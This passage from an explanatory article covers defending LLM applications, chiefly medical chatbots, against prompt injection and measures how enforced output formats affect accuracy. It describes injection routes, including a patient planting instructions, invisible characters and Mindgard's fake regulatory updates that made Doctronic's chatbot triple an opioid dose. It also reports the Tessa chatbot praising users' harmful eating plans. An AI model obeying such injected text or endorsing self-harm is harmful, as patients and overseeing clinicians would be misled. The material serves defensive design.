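Showing the complete leaflet may also be safer legally. *No Prohibition of Dissemination of Information on Prescription-Only Medicinal Products* (Seitz, 2017) discusses a 2011 ruling that lets manufacturers put information about prescription medicines on their websites for people who look for it. The official summary of the ruling covers a "literal and complete" copy of the approved leaflet. It does not address whether a manufacturer may show extracts, as a chatbot limited to relevant passages would.

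Even a complete leaflet may not contain the answer to a patient's question. According to *PRISMA* (2026), the professional leaflet for Novalgina, a brand of the painkiller dipyrone, doesn't cover whether people with G6PD deficiency can take it, although this condition matters for other painkillers. If the chatbot replied with the closest passage, a patient might take the omission as permission. It should instead display a fixed statement that the answer isn't in the leaflet. *FDARxBench* (2026), a test based on American drug labels, includes such questions to check whether a model refuses to answer them.

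### A chatbot that praised harmful plans

OpenAI advises developers to return validated material where possible, because this "can be safer than returning novel generated content". OpenAI gives no measurements to support this advice, but experience with a chatbot called Tessa suggests that it is justified.

The chatbot Tessa gave women at risk of eating disorders a prevention course through text messages, using replies that researchers had written in advance. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reviewed its conversations with 2,409 users, who had sent 52,129 comments. The most common problem was that Tessa could not respond properly to comments its writers had not anticipated.

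Some of Tessa's approved replies encouraged harmful behaviour. Asked when she had felt best about her body, one user said it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. The reply praised her for recognising a moment of confidence and offered to help her feel that way more often. Another user said her healthy eating goal was not to eat, and the reply congratulated her on her hard work.

The researchers replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. After many such changes, they found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines of comments they reviewed from 10 March 2020 onwards, about half of the total. But they relied on reviewers' judgement instead of a fixed standard, and did not test whether users found the new replies better. The revised reply to the user who planned not to eat thanked her for thinking about the question instead of praising her plan, but still didn't address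 the plan.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was not truly rule-based, because it used AI to judge the tone of users' comments. This makes the case more relevant to the leaflet chatbot, in which a model also chooses from approved text. The researchers controlled the wording, but an approved sentence could still be wrong for the person who received it.

User surveys may not reveal such mistakes, because a patient who never saw a warning doesn't know to complain that it was missing. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction with a rule-based chatbot in its first six months of real use, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out missing warnings.

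Chatbots that write their own answers can also serve honest patients well. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* studied chatbots that used medical guidelines to answer questions about rheumatic diseases. An automated evaluation, guided by rheumatologists, found the answers mostly safe and correct. Limiting a chatbot to approved passages therefore makes the most sense where the law restricts what it may say or where users are likely to attack it.

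### Passing symptoms to a doctor

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' second chatbot is an intermediary between patient and doctor. The patient describes her symptoms, and a model searches a medical database for a suitable response. If it finds none, it asks a doctor, then presents the doctor's diagnosis in language the patient can understand. The researchers assume the database and the doctor are trustworthy, but a patient could insert instructions that make the model attribute false or offensive statements to the doctor.

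With context minimisation, the application removes the patient's message before the model writes the reply. The model's earlier summary of the symptoms stays in the context, however, and could include an instruction from the message. A doctor who reads the summary would probably notice an obvious attack, but an attacker can hide instructions in invisible characters. If the response comes from the database, no doctor reads the summary.

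The stronger form removes the summary as well, so the reply depends only on what the doctor or database provided. The patient can no longer influence how the model presents the diagnosis, but the reply also can't respond to anything she said. If she asked whether she could go to work on Monday, the reply will cover that only if the doctor mentioned it.

The third version keeps the summary but has no free-text fields. The model might choose symptoms from a list and record their severity from 0 to 10 and their duration in days, with constrained decoding to enforce the format. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that this prevents the summary from carrying an injection, which is true as long as the lists are too short to encode text. The model that writes the reply can then safely receive the summary and mention, for example, the patient's fever.

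All three versions can still send the doctor false symptoms. When the patient is the attacker, this adds little to what she could do by lying to the doctor in person. False symptoms matter more if someone else wrote the text she pasted in, or if the summary becomes part of her medical record.

The company Doctronic has an AI system that renews some prescriptions in Utah. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the security firm Mindgard got Doctronic's public chatbot to triple a dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, by feeding it fake regulatory updates. SC World reports that the chatbot could put the altered dose into a clinical note, which could then go to a clinician for approval.

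Doctronic told Axios that doctors review prescriptions nationwide before authorising them, and that the Utah programme applies strict eligibility rules. It also said that all its programmes exclude controlled substances such as OxyContin, whatever appears in a conversation or note. If ordinary software enforces that exclusion, an attacker cannot bypass it by persuading the chatbot. The doctor's review is less reliable, since a doctor may notice a tripled dose but cannot notice an allergy that the note leaves out.

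For this reason, the doctor should also be able to read the patient's original message. OpenAI recommends human review in high-stakes fields and says that people who check a summary should have easy access to the original notes. Giving the doctor this access is compatible with the stronger form of context minimisation as long as the doctor does not copy the patient's text into the response. The model that writes the reply still receives only that response.

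### Symptoms that fit no category

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the version without free text to remain useful if a rigid format can describe the symptoms, but often it can't. Suppose a patient writes that her headache reached full strength within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. A form with fields for symptom, severity and duration would record a headache, a 10 and one day. These entries are correct but omit the sudden onset, and a bad migraine could produce the same ones.

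The developer can add a field for how suddenly a symptom began, but only after someone thinks of it. This limit will therefore harm people with rare diseases or unusual combinations of symptoms the most. If the form has no option for them, the model has to choose the nearest category, and the database may return an unhedged answer about the wrong illness.

A "none of these" option prevents that mistake only if the application handles it sensibly. The application could skip the database and send the patient's original message to a doctor, who can ask her questions that the form left out. This takes up doctors' time, and people could deliberately trigger it with nonsense, but a patient with an unusual illness would reach someone who can understand her description.

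## What a fixed answer format costs in accuracy

A model may reason less well when it has to follow a fixed format, so it can make mistakes even when the format has an option for every case. A developer who restricts replies for security may therefore lose accuracy even if nobody attacks. Researchers disagree about the size and cause of this loss.

### The tests that started the dispute

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free text with the data formats JSON, XML and YAML. Their main tests used five models that are now old. Three tasks required reasoning: solving school maths problems, joining the last letters of several words, and tracking objects as people swap them. Four required classification, such as choosing a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases or sorting financial paragraphs into five categories.

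In some tests, the researchers only asked for the format in the prompt. In others, they turned on JSON mode, a setting that makes a model reply in JSON. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| School maths | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| Last letters | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
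| Last letters | Llama 3 8B | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |
| Diagnosis | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1% | 55.5% | 51.9% |
| Diagnosis | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6% | 60.3% | 84.9% |
| Financial paragraphs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.0% | 64.0% | 66.0% |

JSON often lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks, but in classification it usually didn't, and sometimes it raised accuracy a lot. Tam and colleagues suggest that it helped by narrowing the possible answers. One exception was Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy on the financial paragraphs fell from 60.3% to 54.8% in JSON mode.

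Some of the worst reasoning scores have simple explanations. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put its answer before its reasoning in every reply to the last-letter task, so the reasoning came too late to help. Claude 3 Haiku's maths score fell from 86.5% to 23.4% when the prompt asked for JSON with particular fields, but about 60% of those replies had formatting errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo made almost no formatting errors, so they can't explain its losses.

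### The reply from a software company

In November 2024, .txt, a company that sells software for structured output, published Kurt's reply, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt argued that Tam and colleagues had used worse prompts for JSON than for free text. In one JSON-mode prompt, they told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON, the fields to fill in or what the tool was.

Kurt also objected to using Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answer from each reply. In one set of recorded free-text replies, a strict text-matching rule found the correct answer 35% of the time, Claude 57% and a more flexible set of rules 61%. The measured accuracy of free-text replies therefore depends partly on how the answer is extracted.

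Kurt then repeated the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Enforcing the format raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on maths, from 73% to 77% on last letters and from 41% to 44% on swapped objects.

The company had a commercial interest in this result, but it published its code. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, ran the code and confirmed that enforcement did no real harm to Llama 3 8B on these tasks. He noticed that in two of the tasks, Kurt's supposedly unstructured prompts had asked for JSON too, so Kurt had measured the effect of enforcing JSON but not of requesting it. Castillo rewrote those prompts to ask for ordinary text, and the conclusion still held.

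It did not hold for GPT-4o-mini. Free text and enforced JSON scored about the same on maths and last letters, but on swapped objects free text scored 95.1% and enforced JSON 89.8%. When Castillo added three worked examples to the prompt, free text scored 92.7% and enforced JSON 65.9%. His tests support Kurt's complaint about the prompts, but they also support the original claim that a format can reduce accuracy. He did not test the criticism of using Claude to read the answers.

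In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) reused Kurt's prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. Four programs that enforce formats either left the model's accuracy unchanged or raised it by up to 3.7 percentage points. The best of them, Guidance, belongs to the project that hosts the benchmark, so this test isn't fully independent either.

### How a format can change the answer

A model that writes out a calculation can use each intermediate result to predict the next step, but it can't do this if the format requires the answer immediately. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) measured the effect on hard maths problems. GPT-4o solved 56.3% of them in free text, 17.0% when it could reply only with the answer, and 58.7% when the format had a field for reasoning before the answer.

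Enforcing a fixed format can also change the answer by removing the tokens the model would have preferred. Suppose a furniture shop's application asks a model whether a sofa arrived damaged, and accepts only "Yes" or "No". The customer wrote that one leg was loose and that she had tightened it. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| First token | Probability before | Probability after | Final answer |
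|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 25% | 62.5% | Yes |
| "No" | 15% | 37.5% | No |
| "The", which begins an explanation | 60% | 0% | No, nine times out of ten |

If the model can write freely, its final answer is no 69% of the time (15% + 0.9 × 60%). If the software enforces the format, it excludes "The", and with it the explanations, 90% of which would have ended in no. It then scales up the probabilities of yes and no, which makes yes the most likely answer.

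The size of this effect depends on how much probability the permitted tokens had before the restriction, a result that *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) credits to Reddy and colleagues. If "Yes" and "No" had started with 98% of the probability between them, removing the other 2% could have changed little.

A mistake can also occur partway through an answer, because the software checks only whether the next token is valid. Geng and colleagues imagine a model that is about to write "89,000" in a field that doesn't allow commas. After "89", the software blocks the comma, and the model may write "890000" instead, which is valid but ten times too large.

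### Requesting a format and enforcing it

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested the same prompts with and without software that enforced the format. Averaged over six open-weight models and several formats, accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request, perhaps because it changes how much the model writes. About 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free-text ones, and models were most likely to get a question wrong that they had answered correctly in free text when the length changed the most. Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2%.

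Asking for a data format can also change answers that need no reasoning. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models chose one of many equally good answers, such as the name of a tree. Asking for a data format made their choices slightly more conventional on average, although only six of the 44 models changed clearly.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in three models. Requesting a format changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points, whereas enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3 8B and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. Geng and colleagues had found that enforcement slightly helped Llama 3.1 8B. The loss evidently depends on more than the model, so developers need to compare free text, a requested format and an enforced one on their own task.

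### Results for newer and smaller models

Some newer models handle simple formats well. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost no accuracy on average in Lee and colleagues' tests, with or without enforced JSON. GPT-5.4 nano also did well with JSON, but enforced XML lowered its maths score by 59 percentage points because it wrote placeholders instead of doing the calculations.

Fan used a much more demanding format, with fields for restating the problem, listing the known values, planning the solution and checking each step. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on hard maths fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Much of this drop came from a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply, which cut off 49% of its answers. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0%. A developer who caps reply length has to leave room for the format as well as the answer. Haiku's score did not fall when the format had only a reasoning field and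 an answer field.

The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in the demanding format. But when Fan later repeated another experiment with this format, Sonnet scored 60% and then 63%, down from 93% originally. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service. That may be right, but it is still uncertain how well Sonnet copes with the format. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition maths, but the difference was seven problems out of 133 and could be due to chance. Fan did not test software that enforces a detailed format token by token.

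Even a large model can lose accuracy when its output format is enforced. According to *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), enforcing the format helped some weaker models write JSON records, but reduced the accuracy of Hermes 4, a model with 405 billion parameters, from 92.5% to 35.0%.

Small models are attractive for reading untrusted text because they are cheap to run. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When Ray only requested JSON in the prompt, every reply was valid and 91.5% were correct. When Ray enforced the format, every reply was still valid but only 48.0% were correct. Every failure included a wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

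A calendar would accept that entry, so a developer who counts only invalid replies would not notice the problem. Ray recommends reporting valid but wrong replies separately. In a broader test of three small models, enforcing the format raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100%, but raised the share that were valid but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

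The usual remedy is to let the model reason in free text and restrict only its final answer. Tam and colleagues tried this in 2024 by asking the model for an ordinary answer and then having it convert that answer to the required format. Most models scored almost as well as they did in free text.

Later tests support separating the answer from its formatting. Lee and colleagues compared a single formatted reply with two calls, one to answer and one to format. Using two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly reduced it in two, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Letting the model use its built-in reasoning before a formatted reply improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11. In Fan's tests, reasoning before formatting recovered about 80% of Haiku's lost accuracy and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

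A model can also write freely and then format its answer in a single call. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, after which software enforces the format.

Enforcing the format seems to do little harm once the reasoning is complete. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) compared JSON answers with and without enforcement on the last-letter task, using the same free reasoning for both. Enforcement raised each of the six models' average scores by 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points, though most of these gains are smaller than the reported margins of error. Reasoning freely first can't supply information that the format leaves out, which was the main problem for the bug-fixing agent.

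None of these accuracy tests involved an attacker. A model that reads an attacker's text may copy an instruction from it into its reasoning. Ordinary software should therefore discard the reasoning, check the final value, and pass only that value to a model that can act. A reasoning field in a JSON reply should also be discarded, because it contains free text even when the reply is valid.

A model that formats the answer in a second call reads the reasoning, so it needs the same restrictions as any other quarantined model. The developer should avoid showing the reasoning to users if the application restricts what they may read. A caller who controls the output format can sometimes use it to weaken a model's refusals, so the developer should set the format.

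### Coverage, errors and delay

Developers usually describe a JSON format in a schema, which lists the fields and the values each may hold. Programs that enforce schemas don't support every schema feature, and some are slow. Geng and colleagues tested six of these programs on thousands of schemas from real software. The table shows how often replies were valid with four of the programs and without enforcement. OpenAI's figures come from a different model, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

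| Program | Simple schemas | Complicated schemas | Time per token, simple schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 90% | 13% | 15.4 ms |
| Guidance | 96% | 41% | 6.4 ms |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 39% | 30.0 ms |
| Outlines | 95% | 3% | 30.3 ms |
| OpenAI | 89% | 9% | Not measured |

Guidance was faster than the model alone because it fills in text that the schema already determines, such as field names. Outlines needed about 3.5 seconds to prepare a simple schema. It often took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process enumerated values, limits on list length and similar features, which are among the most useful for security. These results date from January 2025, and the programs may have improved since.

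For a developer who relies on the format for security, the worst error is letting an invalid reply through. A field meant for one of five values could then contain a sentence. In a separate set of tests covering 45 categories of schema features, XGrammar allowed at least one invalid reply in 38 categories, and Guidance in one. The application should therefore check the finished reply with separate software, even when the model's provider promises to enforce the schema. OpenAI's service rejected most of the complicated schemas, but its replies to those it accepted were always valid. Rejecting a schema is safer than allowing an invalid reply, because the developer discovers the rejection before any user sends a message.
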